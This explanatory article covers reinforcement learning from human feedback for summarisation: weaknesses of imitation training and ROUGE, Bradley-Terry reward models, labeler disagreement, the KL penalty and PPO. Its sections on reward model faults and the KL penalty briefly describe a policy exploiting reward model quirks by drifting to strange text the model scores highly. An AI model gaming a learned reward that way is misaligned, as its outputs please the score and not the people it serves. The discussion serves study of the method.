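# Reinforcement learning from human feedback for summarisation: reward models, the cost of human rankings, and the limits they set

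## What problem were human rankings meant to solve?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback trains an AI model on people's judgments of its output. People compare several outputs for the same input and pick the best. A second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model is then trained to produce outputs that the second scores highly. Developers now use the method on general-purpose chatbots, but some of its early large trials were on a narrower task, writing short summaries. OpenAI did much of that work. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues tested the method on news articles and Reddit posts in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues used larger models in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), and they monitored the labelers, the people who judged the summaries for pay, much more closely.

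Summarisation suited learning from human feedback because nobody has a formula for a good summary. As substitutes for one, researchers had trained models to imitate summaries written by people and scored the results with ROUGE, a program that counts the words a model's summary shares with a human-written one. Human rankings were meant to improve on both the training and the scoring.

### Training by imitation

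A language model writes a summary one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given the source text and the tokens already chosen, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary (50,257 of them in GPT-2, the model that Ziegler and colleagues used). The software picks one, appends it, and repeats the step until the summary ends. The probability of a whole summary *y* of a text *x* is therefore a product:

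$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

The model first learns these probabilities by predicting the next token in a very large collection of web pages and books. Researchers then turn it into a summariser by supervised fine-tuning on texts paired with human-written summaries, called reference summaries. They adjust the model to make each reference more probable by minimising the sum of −log *p* over the reference's tokens.

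That sum depends only on the probability of the reference's own words. Suppose a reference reads "My sister crashed my car", and after "My" the model gives "sister" a probability of 0.2. The token adds −ln 0.2, about 1.6, to the loss, whether most of the other 0.8 went to "sibling", which would keep the summary true, or to "brother", which would make it false. The first reason Stiennon and colleagues give for distrusting likelihood as a training target is that it doesn't distinguish between inventing a fact and choosing a synonym.

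"Learning to summarize from human feedback" raises two further objections to training a model to imitate human-written summaries. The first is that the model learns to predict each word from a human's preceding words but has to predict from its own when it writes a summary, so an early mistake can lead it into contexts that training never covered. Searching for high-probability summaries often helps, but it also produces repetition and other oddities. The second objection is that the model has to put probability on every reference summary, including the bad ones.

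Reference summaries can contain material that the article does not support. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) took 500 BBC articles, each with a one-sentence summary by the journalist, and had three annotators mark anything in a summary that the article did not support. All three marked at least one word in 76.9% of the journalists' summaries. The rates for the four models in the study ranged from 73.1% to 79.3%. The journalists had written their summaries to introduce the articles, and presumably knew the extra facts to be true. But when the models added material from outside the article, it was wrong more than 90% of the time. They had learned to add background but lacked the knowledge to do so accurately.

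Smaller samples from the same years gave similar results. When Ziegler and colleagues checked 30 summaries per dataset from their model fine-tuned on reference summaries, only 8 of the Reddit summaries and 19 of the news summaries were accurate to the source. The model often swapped names or combined sentences in ways that made them false. Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Summarization*, found factual inconsistencies in 60 of 200 summaries from a range of published systems. One summary described a teacher who had tackled a gunman as the person who opened fire. These rates come from models with under a billion parameters, and much larger models have since become more reliable, although supervised fine-tuning still uses the same loss.

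OpenAI summed up the objection when it announced the 2020 work, saying that people usually want good answers from a model, which is a different goal from imitating humans.

### Grading by word overlap

ROUGE came out of an earlier attempt to save on human labour. By the estimate of Lin, in *ROUGE*, the 2004 paper that introduced the package, even a simple manual evaluation at the scale of the field's main annual contest would take more than 3,000 hours. ROUGE replaces the judges with a count. ROUGE-N is the share of the reference's *n*-word sequences that also turn up in the candidate summary:

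$$\text{ROUGE-}N = \frac{\text{matching } n\text{-word sequences}}{n\text{-word sequences in the reference}}$$

ROUGE-L uses the longest run of words that the two texts share in the same order, allowing gaps.

If the reference is "Police killed the gunman", one of Lin's sentences, the candidate "Officers shot the attacker dead" is true but shares only one of the reference's four words ("the"), so it scores 0.25 on ROUGE-1 and zero on ROUGE-2. The candidate "The gunman killed police" is false but scores 1.0 on ROUGE-1 and 0.33 on ROUGE-2. It also scores higher on ROUGE-L, which takes some account of word order, by 0.5 to 0.25.

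This also happens with real systems. One model in the study by Maynez and colleagues summarised an article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The summary called him Nigel, put him in another party and said he had won the mayoralty. It still scored 45.7 out of 100 on ROUGE-1, well above the average of 38.4 for the best system in the study. Across the whole sample, ROUGE-1 had a rank correlation of about 0.2 with human judgments of faithfulness. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also reports, from other work, that a summary can be full of invented content and still score well.

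A second difficulty, unrelated to truth, is that people disagree about what a summary should include. Kryściński and colleagues had people summarise news articles and highlight the sentences they had relied on. The articles averaged more than 16 sentences, yet three or more annotators agreed on fewer than one sentence per article on average. A single reference thus records one person's choice among many defensible ones, and ROUGE gives a lower score to a summary that made another choice. Adding references did not fix this. When the team tried five and then ten per article, ROUGE's correlation with human ratings mostly got weaker.

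Stiennon and colleagues tested how often various measures agreed with a labeler's choice between two summaries of the same Reddit post. Both summaries came from the same model, so no pair set a strong system against a weak one. Guessing would match the labeler's choice 50% of the time.

| Source of both summaries | ROUGE | Summary length | Probability under the 6.7B supervised model | Another labeler |
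|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, 1.3 billion parameters | 57.7% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 68.6% |
| Supervised model, 6.7 billion parameters | 56.9% | 56.9% | 54.3% | 70.8% |
| Model trained on human feedback, 6.7 billion parameters | 49.9% | 55.8% | 47.3% | 60.4% |

On summaries from the larger supervised model, ROUGE predicted people's preferences no better than summary length did. On summaries from the model trained on human feedback, it did no better than chance. Part of that drop is probably because the summaries being compared were closer in quality, since labelers also agreed with one another less often there (60.4% of the time, with a standard error of about six points). But length kept most of its modest predictive value, while ROUGE lost all of it. The probability column also supports the previous complaint, because once the summaries had improved, the imitation objective did not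 predict which of two summaries people would prefer. A team that relied on either ROUGE or the imitation objective would have had no signal for improving the summaries further.

### Two collections of text

The choice of training text mattered more than it might seem, because on some datasets a program can do well without summarising anything.

CNN/Daily Mail, then the standard benchmark, is the clearest case. It pairs news articles averaging 781 tokens with summaries of about 56 tokens. The summaries are bullet-point highlights that news editors write for the website, and *At Which Level Should We Extract?* (2020) notes that, as a result, methods that copy from the article do well on them. News stories also put the important information first, and annotators working for Kryściński and colleagues found nearly 60% of it in the first third of the article. Simply copying the first three sentences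 is therefore hard to beat. In *Get To The Point* (2017), which introduced a well-known neural summariser, this "lead-3" baseline had a ROUGE-1 score of 40.34, while the paper's best model had 39.53.

Human judges also preferred lead-3. Labelers for Stiennon and colleagues gave it an average of 6.23 out of 7, against 5.54 for the reference summaries. Most of the gap arose because lead-3 summaries are 50% longer, but after a correction for length they still scored slightly higher, at 5.68. The researchers looked at 20 cases, out of 143, in which labelers had strongly preferred the copied sentences. In 13 of them the reference left out a key point, often because the editor could assume readers had seen the headline, which the dataset omits. In 10 the reference contained information missing from the article. A model that imitated such references perfectly would have done no better than one that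 copied sentences from the article.

They therefore trained on Reddit posts and kept the news articles to test whether the model could summarise those too. Reddit users often end a long post with a short summary marked "TL;DR" ("too long; didn't read"), and an existing dataset had gathered about 3 million such posts. The team removed duplicates, posts from forums that outsiders would struggle to follow, posts longer than 512 tokens and posts on some sensitive topics. It then kept only the 123,169 posts whose summaries ran from 24 to 48 tokens, so that differences in length would not obscure differences in quality. These posts were a narrow base for a general summariser, since 54% came from a single forum about relationships and about two thirds came from that forum and two similar ones.

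These references also have faults. In one post, a 20-year-old who has had a girlfriend but never gone on a formal date asks for advice about a first date at the beach. In the TL;DR, the poster calls it a first date "after 3 years in a relationship", which a reader who had not seen the post would probably misunderstand. The supervised model's summary is clear and includes the right question, but omits that this is the writer's first date ever. Stiennon and colleagues defined a good summary as one that faithfully conveys the post to somebody who sees only the summary.

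### Comparing instead of scoring

People can judge summaries by scoring each one or by comparing them. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent, fine-grained scores, and that comparisons were almost as useful on artificial test tasks. Choosing the better of two summaries doesn't require a scoring scale that each labeler must hold steady over hundreds of posts and share with every other labeler. Comparing also reduces the reading per summary, since the labeler reads the post only once for several summaries. Ziegler and colleagues reduced it further by asking labelers to choose the best of four.

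A choice between summaries does not record whether the winner was slightly better or far better. Stiennon and colleagues therefore also had labelers record how confident they were on a nine-point scale. Ratings can also be useful. Böhm and colleagues trained a summariser in 2019 on human ratings of 2,500 news summaries, and people preferred its output to that of a system optimised for ROUGE. Stiennon and colleagues used seven-point ratings to evaluate finished models. The practical argument for comparisons is that they help researchers get consistent answers from many people, but this depends on what those people check. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some of their labelers had favoured copied sentences because copying is quick to verify.

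Comparisons do address each of the complaints about imitation. A labeler who has read the post can reject "brother" and let "sibling" pass. A poor reference can simply lose. And the summaries under judgment are ones that models wrote, so the feedback covers the mistakes they really make. What remains is to turn a pile of such choices into a better summariser, which Stiennon and colleagues did in a loop of three steps:

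1. They collected comparisons. For each post they drew summaries from several sources, among them the reference, the supervised model and the current policy (the term in reinforcement learning for the model in training). Labelers saw two and chose the better one.
2. They fitted a reward model to the choices. This is a network that takes a post and a summary and returns a single score, with the gap between two scores standing for the odds that a labeler would prefer one summary to the other.
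3. They optimised the policy against the reward model. The policy wrote a summary, the reward model scored it, and an algorithm named PPO adjusted the policy towards higher scores, with a penalty for drifting too far from the supervised model.

The reward model is needed because people can't judge summaries as quickly as training produces them. Each final training run went through a million summaries, while the labelers supplied 64,832 comparisons over the whole project. As the policies improved, the labelers compared their new summaries too, and each new reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected up to that point.

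## How is a reward model trained from human rankings?

Researchers convert labelers' choices into scores using a formula for paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The formula turns the scores of two summaries into the odds that one is chosen over the other. Training uses it in reverse, to find the scores that make the labelers' actual choices most probable.

### Turning scores into odds

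The Bradley-Terry model gives each item a positive strength *p*. The chance that a judge picks A over B is A's share of their combined strength:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{p_A}{p_A + p_B}$$

An item of strength 3 therefore beats an item of strength 1 three times in four. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so it is easier to write each strength as the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$. Dividing top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$, as Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, does in deriving the reward model's loss, gives

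$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the two scores are the same. The gap between the scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-scoring summary is preferred. A gap of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1, or a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 means an 88% chance. Stiennon and colleagues used this relationship to check their dataset, and found that the reference summaries their filters had removed scored on average more than 0.5 lower than the ones they kept, which means odds of at least 1.6 to 1 against the removed summaries.

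The same formula follows from a simple model of a fallible labeler. Suppose each summary has a true score, and the labeler perceives that score plus a random error and picks whichever summary seems higher. If the errors are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the chance of picking A is exactly σ of the difference in true scores, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains. In this model, labelers disagree because they misperceive the scores, and they disagree more often when the true scores are close.

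The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

where *x* is the post, *y_w* the summary that won and *y_l* the one that lost. Suppose the reward model currently scores summary A at 1.2 and summary B at 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so the model gives A a 69% chance. The table shows what happens for each possible label if the scores move directly down the slope of the loss, with a step size of 0.1.

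| Labeler's choice | Probability the model gave it | Loss | New score of A | New score of B | New probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.37 | 1.231 | 0.369 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.31 | 1.17 | 1.131 | 0.469 | 0.66 |

Each label raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's by the same amount. The size of this push is one minus the probability that the model gave to the actual choice, so a surprising label moves the scores more than twice as far here as an expected one. The gap between the scores stops growing when the opposing pushes cancel. If 69 of 100 labelers chose A and 31 chose B, this would happen at a gap of 0.8 (69 × 0.31 = 31 × 0.69).

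In a real network, the update changes the weights, so it also shifts the scores of other summaries that resemble A or B. This is how the model can score summaries that no labeler has seen, and why Stiennon and colleagues could usually collect a single label per comparison.

### Where the zero goes

Scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same probability and the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4, because the comparisons determine only the differences between scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), describes this in terms of what the data can identify. Labelers compare only summaries of the same post, so a model that added 5 to the score of every summary of one post, and left the scores for other posts unchanged, would fit the labels equally well. If a summary of one post scores 2 and a summary of another scores 1, that is therefore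 weak evidence that the first summary is better.

Researchers choose the zero point of a reward model's scores by convention. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the trained model's scores so that the reference summaries averaged 0. A positive score therefore means roughly that a summary is better than a typical reference.

Ziegler and colleagues also fixed the scale. They normalised the scores of the original language model's samples to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so that the reward stayed comparable each time they retrained the reward model. Unlike a shift, rescaling changes the predictions. Doubling the scores in the example would turn a 69% chance into 83%. After rescaling, a higher score still means a better summary, but the gap between two scores is no longer the log of the odds.

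### More than two answers at a time

With four options, the logistic function becomes a softmax, in which each option's chance of winning is its share of the total strength. Ziegler and colleagues trained on best-of-four choices with the loss

$$\text{loss} = -\log \frac{e^{r(x, y_b)}}{\sum_{i=0}^{3} e^{r(x, y_i)}}$$

where *y_b* is the option the labeler picked. If the four scores are 1.2, 0.4, 0 and −0.6, the first option has a 52% chance and choosing it costs a loss of 0.65. With only two options the formula reduces to the pairwise one.

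Showing a labeler more summaries of each post yields more comparisons for the amount of text read. At the Reddit dataset's limits of 512 tokens per post and 48 per summary, judging two summaries means reading 608 tokens and gives one comparison. Choosing the best of four means reading 704 tokens and gives three, between the chosen summary and each of the others. But this choice doesn't rank the other three summaries, and it is hard to make consistently. Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on only about 60% of such choices, and with their hired labelers on 46% of the Reddit ones. Guessing would give 25% agreement.

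A full ranking records the order of all the answers. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI adopted rankings for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow many kinds of instructions. Labelers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of *K* answers implies *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36.

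These comparisons are far from independent. If A beats B and B beats C, then A must beat C. Each of nine answers appears in eight comparisons, so a labeler who misreads one answer can get all eight wrong. Nine answers can be ranked in 362,880 orders, fewer than the 524,288 possible outcomes of 19 independent yes-or-no choices, so the 36 comparisons from one ranking carry about half the information of 36 independent ones.

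The dependence caused trouble in training. When the InstructGPT team shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, each answer turned up in up to *K* − 1 separate updates, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. The team's remedy was to process all the comparisons from a prompt together and average their losses:

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{(w,\,l)} \log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

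The sum runs over every pair in the ranking. Averaging over the pairs stops a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as one with four. Grouping also saves computation, since the network scores each answer once and reuses the score in every pair. The team reported much better accuracy on held-out comparisons.

Another option is to model the whole ranking. The Plackett-Luce model treats a ranking as a series of choices, first the best of all *K*, then the best of the remaining *K* − 1, and so on. It multiplies the softmax probabilities of these choices to get the probability of the ranking. Ziegler and colleagues' loss models only the first choice. Lambert notes that the developers of Starling, an early open chatbot, trained their reward model with Plackett-Luce.

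### Near-ties and clear wins

All these losses use only the order of the answers. Stiennon and colleagues had their labelers' confidence ratings, but their loss treats hesitant and emphatic choices alike. Meta tried to use the strength of preference in Llama 2 by subtracting a margin from the score gap inside the logistic function. With a margin of 1, a pair scored 1.2 and 0.4 would have a loss of 0.80 instead of 0.37, even if the labeler preferred the higher-scored answer, so training would push the scores further apart. According to Lambert, Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because the benefit shrank as the models grew, and no variant has become standard since.

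Close calls pose the opposite problem, because the Bradley-Terry model has no outcome for a tie. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested two older formulas that allow ties. For one of them, Rao and Kupper assumed that judges can't perceive differences below some threshold. If the threshold is set so that equally good summaries tie half the time, then for the pair scored 1.2 and 0.4, A has a 43% chance of winning, B has a 13% chance, and the chance of a tie is 44%. On the Reddit summaries, adding about 14,000 near-tied pairs to the training data as if they were clear wins made the results worse, but the formulas that allow ties avoided this. The experiment used DPO, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, and a model picked out the near-ties, so it is indirect evidence about how to handle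 pairs that people can't decide between.

### Building and training the network

Stiennon and colleagues built the reward model from the supervised model, which could already process a post and its summary. They replaced the last layer, which produces next-token probabilities, with a linear "head" that turns the network's internal state into one number. In the 6.7-billion-parameter version, that state is a list of 4,096 numbers. The head multiplies each by a weight, initially random, and adds up the results. Today, the head usually uses the state at the last token, after the network has processed the post and the whole summary.

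Training adjusts the whole network, so its internal states come to represent whatever helps predict labelers' choices. Liu and colleagues point out that if training adjusted only the head, fitting it would amount to logistic regression on the difference between the network's internal states for the two summaries.

The team trained the reward model on each comparison once, in batches of 64, so the full set allowed only about a thousand updates. Ziegler and colleagues had also stopped after one pass, to avoid overfitting to a small amount of human data. Lambert writes that a single pass is still the most common practice in late 2026.

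With so few updates, the order of the data and the head's random starting weights both affected the result. Stiennon and colleagues therefore tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten random seeds, and kept the model that did best on held-out comparisons. For this selection, they used only labels given with enough confidence that they expected 80% to match the researchers' own choices. They kept low-confidence labels in the training data because even noisy labels carried some information, and leaving them out made the reward model less accurate. Leaving out the labelers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

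The November 2026 version of Lambert's textbook still gives a language model with a linear head and the Bradley-Terry loss as the default. The reward model doesn't have to be the same size as the policy. The InstructGPT team used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training larger reward models could be unstable.

### What the reward model had learned

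A reward model could predict many choices from superficial cues, so Stiennon and colleagues tested theirs on pairs built to separate good summaries from bad ones. In one test, labelers made small edits to improve summaries, and other labelers chose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. The second group preferred the edited version 84.1% of the time. The 6.7B reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, and the 1.3B model did so 79.4% of the time.

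The reward model was sensitive to changes in meaning, even when an edit changed a single word, but it sometimes lowered the score after a correction. When a labeler corrected "loved" to "liked" in a summary about a girl's feelings for the writer, the score rose by 0.82, which more than doubles the summary's odds of being preferred. But when another labeler corrected "friend" to "phone" in a summary about a smashed phone, the score fell by 0.64.

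The team also built artificial pairs in which one summary was meant to be clearly better. The table gives the share of pairs in which each model scored the better summary higher.

| Better summary | Worse summary | 1.3B model | 6.7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summary | The same with people's roles swapped | 92.9% | 97.2% |
| First three sentences of the post | The same sentences shuffled | 68.1% | 75.5% |
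| Title of the post | Title of another post in the same forum | 98.8% | 97.2% |
| Title of the post | The title printed twice | 84.6% | 58.4% |
| Reference from a forum for embarrassing stories | The same plus "What should I do?" | 34.3% | 74.5% |

The result on swapped roles is the most encouraging, since the two summaries contain almost the same words and ROUGE-1 would score them almost equally. The last two rows show how specific the faults were. People don't ask for advice in the forum for embarrassing stories, yet the smaller model usually gave a higher score to a summary that ended with a request for it. It had probably learned this from the relationship forums that dominate the dataset. The larger model had fewer faults overall and mostly avoided this one, but it was much worse at rejecting a repeated title.

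The reward model's errors over length were more systematic. When an edit improved a summary but made it shorter, labelers preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the 6.7B model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. There was no such gap for improving edits that made the summary longer, which the model favoured 89.2% of the time and labelers 88.6%, according to the paper's appendix, where the figures differ slightly from those in the main text. So the labelers also favoured longer improvements more often than shorter ones, and the reward model exaggerated a leaning already in its training data. The model's average rate over all edits is close to the labelers' rate, which hides the gap on edits that shortened the summary.

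The same caution applies to the test on news articles, which the reward model had never seen in training. The 6.7B model agreed with labelers on 66.5% of pairs, nearly as often as labelers agreed with one another (66.9%), but simply choosing the longer summary agreed with labelers 62.4% of the time, only about four points less than the model. The evidence is stronger on Reddit posts, where the model agreed with labelers on roughly 70% of pairs from the supervised models and choosing the longer summary did little better than chance.

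A reward model that predicts a labeler's choices as well as another labeler does can still improve, because a panel of labelers predicts them better than one labeler does. On the news articles, panels of at least three labelers predicted another labeler's choice 74.5% of the time, although the standard error was almost seven points.

### When labelers want different things

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that everyone's choices reflect one set of scores, and that departures from it are random and independent. Preferences therefore can't go in circles. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A must usually beat C. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists cycles among the ways real preferences break the model, since a different quality may decide each comparison. Pooling people's rankings can also create a cycle, even when each person is consistent. If three labelers rank three summaries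 A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The model's best fit gives all three the same score and predicts an even chance for every pair.

Stiennon and colleagues give an example in which labelers seem to have weighed the qualities of a summary differently. A woman without a mother in her life wrote that she dreaded shopping for a wedding dress. One summary captured the gist but attributed to her a doubt she had not expressed, while the other was accurate but missed the main point. Four labelers chose the first and three the second. A reward model fitted to those seven votes alone would score the first summary higher by ln(4/3), or about 0.29. Two nearly identical summaries that labelers chose between almost at random could produce the same gap, so a single score can't distinguish disagreement about priorities from indifference.

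The usual loss also ignores who made each choice. *PEBS* (2026) objects that the resulting reward model describes an average rater who may not match any actual one. The model may not even reflect the average preference. Suppose 40 of 100 raters favour A with a score gap of 3, so each picks A 95% of the time, and the other 60 favour B with a gap of 1.5, so each picks A 18% of the time. The average gap is 0.3 in A's favour, but only about 49 of the 100 choices go to A, so the reward model scores B slightly higher. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) concludes that a pooled score reflects a rule for combining people's preferences, which depends on who was sampled and on the loss, and that it should not be treated as a neutral record of what humans prefer.

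How much this matters depends on how different the labelers are. In a test for InstructGPT, OpenAI split its labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of labelers in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of the new group 69.6%. The drop of about three points is modest, but OpenAI had screened these labelers for the same project, so the test provides little evidence of how well the scores would suit a more varied public.

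Statisticians have proposed several fixes. The simplest, which Liu and colleagues review, gives each labeler a reliability β that multiplies the score gap. With a gap of 0.8, a labeler with β = 2 picks the better summary 83% of the time, and one with β = 0.5 only 60%. This stops careless labelers from blurring the scores, but still assumes that everyone would rank the summaries in the same order if they paid attention. *PEBS* uses partial pooling, a compromise between one fit for everybody and a separate fit for each labeler. The fits for labelers with little data stay close to the group's. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) goes further, using a different reward function for each type of person and a model that infers a new person's function from a few comparisons.

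These methods need more information than anonymous pairwise choices provide. If 60% of choices favour A, every labeler may lean slightly towards A, or 60% of them may always choose it. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that pairwise choices alone can't reveal the mix of labeler types, but rankings of three or more answers can. This is a reason to collect rankings besides saving reading time. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) proposes recording how long each choice took. Under a standard psychological model of decisions, response times help to measure the strength of a preference. The paper proves that, if rewards are linear, response times allow a consistent estimate of the population's average preference even when labelers are anonymous.

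Even with better estimates, researchers still have to decide what to estimate. Liu and colleagues consider this the central difficulty, since the target could be an average, the preferences of a subgroup, a personal score for each user or some compromise that protects minorities. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) raises the more basic doubt that some labelers have no preference until asked. If so, combining their answers more carefully can't recover a preference, because none existed beforehand.

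In the summarisation experiments, Stiennon and colleagues explicitly defined a good summary by their own judgment, and hired labelers because they could not make enough comparisons themselves. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls this arrangement "extension" and argues that it lets designers treat disagreement as noise, which they could not do if the labelers were there to represent the public. This argument seems right for this project, although the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons. Agreement rose to about 95% on comparisons they had discussed. Discussion can make people conform as well as correct their mistakes, but the size of the rise suggests that much of the disagreement was not a fixed difference in taste.

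Small errors in the scores matter because the next step trains the policy on them. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* warns that when training follows the scores closely, a slight difference between two answers' scores can shift a lot of probability from one answer to the other.

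## How is the summariser trained against the reward model?

Before training, researchers set a number, β, that controls the penalty for moving the policy away from the supervised model. β is the main factor in how far a small difference in score shifts the policy's probabilities. Without the penalty, training would favour whatever text the reward model scored highest, however strange.

### A score at the end, minus a penalty

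Reinforcement learning treats writing a summary as a series of actions, each of which is a choice of the next token. The policy makes each choice based on the post and the tokens written so far. The episode ends when the policy produces a special end token or reaches the length limit, which was 48 tokens for Stiennon and colleagues. The reward model returns a score only at the end, because it learned from judgments of whole summaries. Many other uses of reinforcement learning discount later rewards, so that they count for less than immediate ones. Developers of language models almost never do this. Lambert explains that the score belongs to the whole text, so there is no good reason for early tokens to receive a smaller share.

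The policy starts as a copy of the supervised model, and training raises the average of this reward:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here *r* is the reward model's score, π(*y*|*x*) is the policy's probability of writing summary *y* for post *x*, and π^SFT is the same probability for the supervised model. Suppose a summary scores 2.0 and the policy is about 1.2 million times as likely to write it as the supervised model is. The natural logarithm of that ratio is 14 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If β is 0.05, the reward is 2.0 − 0.05 × 14 = 1.3.

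A factor of 1.2 million can build up from modest increases in the probability of each token. Spread over a 40-token summary, 14 nats is 0.35 per token, so the policy only has to make each token about 1.4 times as probable as the supervised model does. The KL divergence between the policy and the supervised model is the average log ratio over the summaries that the policy writes. For Stiennon and colleagues' main 6.7B policy, it was 14 nats at the end of training.

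They give two reasons for the penalty. It is meant to keep the policy close to the kinds of summary that the reward model saw in training, since the reward model's scores for very different text may be meaningless. It is also meant to keep the policy exploring instead of settling on one way of summarising each post. The log ratio grows as the policy becomes more certain of a particular summary, so putting all the probability on one summary increases the penalty. The penalty had a further use when Ziegler and colleagues trained a model to continue a passage in a given style. Their labelers judged only the style, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

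The penalty only partly protects variety. It is an average over the policy's own summaries, so it is large when the policy writes something that the supervised model almost never would, but small when the policy merely stops writing some of the supervised model's usual summaries. Lambert notes that this direction of the KL divergence lets a model concentrate on one kind of good answer and leave out others.

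Nor does β fix the distance in advance. When Stiennon and colleagues trained three 1.3B policies against the same reward model, lowering β from 0.10 to 0.07 and then 0.05 raised the final KL divergence from 3.8 nats to 9.4 and then 19.0. Halving the coefficient thus let the policy move five times as far. Ziegler and colleagues found that even runs with the same β could end at quite different distances, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training to reach a target:

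$$\beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t), \qquad e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\ -0.2,\ 0.2\right)$$

If the target is 8 nats and the policy has reached 12, it is 50% over the target. The formula caps this error at 20%, so β rises by 2% before the next step. Lambert says most developers now keep β fixed.

### The policy that training aims for

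A short derivation gives the policy with the highest possible average reward. For one post, training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Dividing by −β turns this into a minimisation, and moving the score inside the logarithm gives

$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}}\right]$$

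The denominator would be a probability distribution if it added up to 1. Call its sum over all possible summaries *Z*(*x*), and define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi^{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence between π and π\*, minus log *Z*(*x*). *Z*(*x*) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are the same. The best policy is therefore π\*, whose probabilities are the supervised model's, each multiplied by exp(score/β) and then rescaled so that they add up to 1. This formula later became the starting point for DPO.

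Suppose a post has only two possible summaries. The supervised model gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, their scores are 0 and 1, and β is 0.5. The weights are 0.6 × *e*⁰ = 0.6 and 0.4 × *e*² ≈ 2.96, so the second summary's probability rises from 0.4 to 2.96/3.56, or about 0.83. The table compares this policy with two others.

| Policy | Probability of the second summary | Average score | KL divergence (nats) | Reward after penalty |
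|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised model, unchanged | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Optimal policy | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Always writes the second summary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.54 |

Always writing the better summary gives the highest average score, but the penalty more than cancels the gain.

The formula also shows how strongly a small β amplifies differences in the reward model's scores. If β were 1, a score gap of 1 would multiply the optimal policy's odds of writing the higher-scoring summary by about 2.7, which matches the labelers' odds of preferring it. At 0.05, the value used for the main summarisation policies, the multiplier would be *e*²⁰, or about 485 million. Even a gap of 0.1, at which labelers would pick the higher-scoring summary only 52.5% of the time, would multiply the odds by more than 7. But an error that shifts the scores of all summaries of a post equally has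 no effect on the optimal policy, because it multiplies every weight by the same amount and *Z*(*x*) cancels it.

In practice, the policy can't be computed directly from the formula, because *Z*(*x*) is a sum over every possible summary. With GPT-2's vocabulary there are more than 10²²⁵ sequences of 48 tokens. In a small test with an artificial reward, Ziegler and colleagues estimated the optimal trade-off between reward and KL divergence by sampling, and used it as a benchmark for their trained policies. For real summaries, training has to approach the optimum in small steps.

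### One round of PPO

The score arrives only after a series of random draws, so ordinary training methods can't trace it back through the tokens to the policy's weights. Policy-gradient methods get around this with an identity from calculus, ∇π = π∇log π, which turns the slope of the average reward into an average that sampling can estimate:

$$\nabla\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\left[R(x, y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

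The software samples a summary, finds the change in the weights that would make that summary more probable, and multiplies the change by the reward. Supervised fine-tuning makes the same kind of change, but it makes the reference summaries more probable and doesn't scale the change by a reward.

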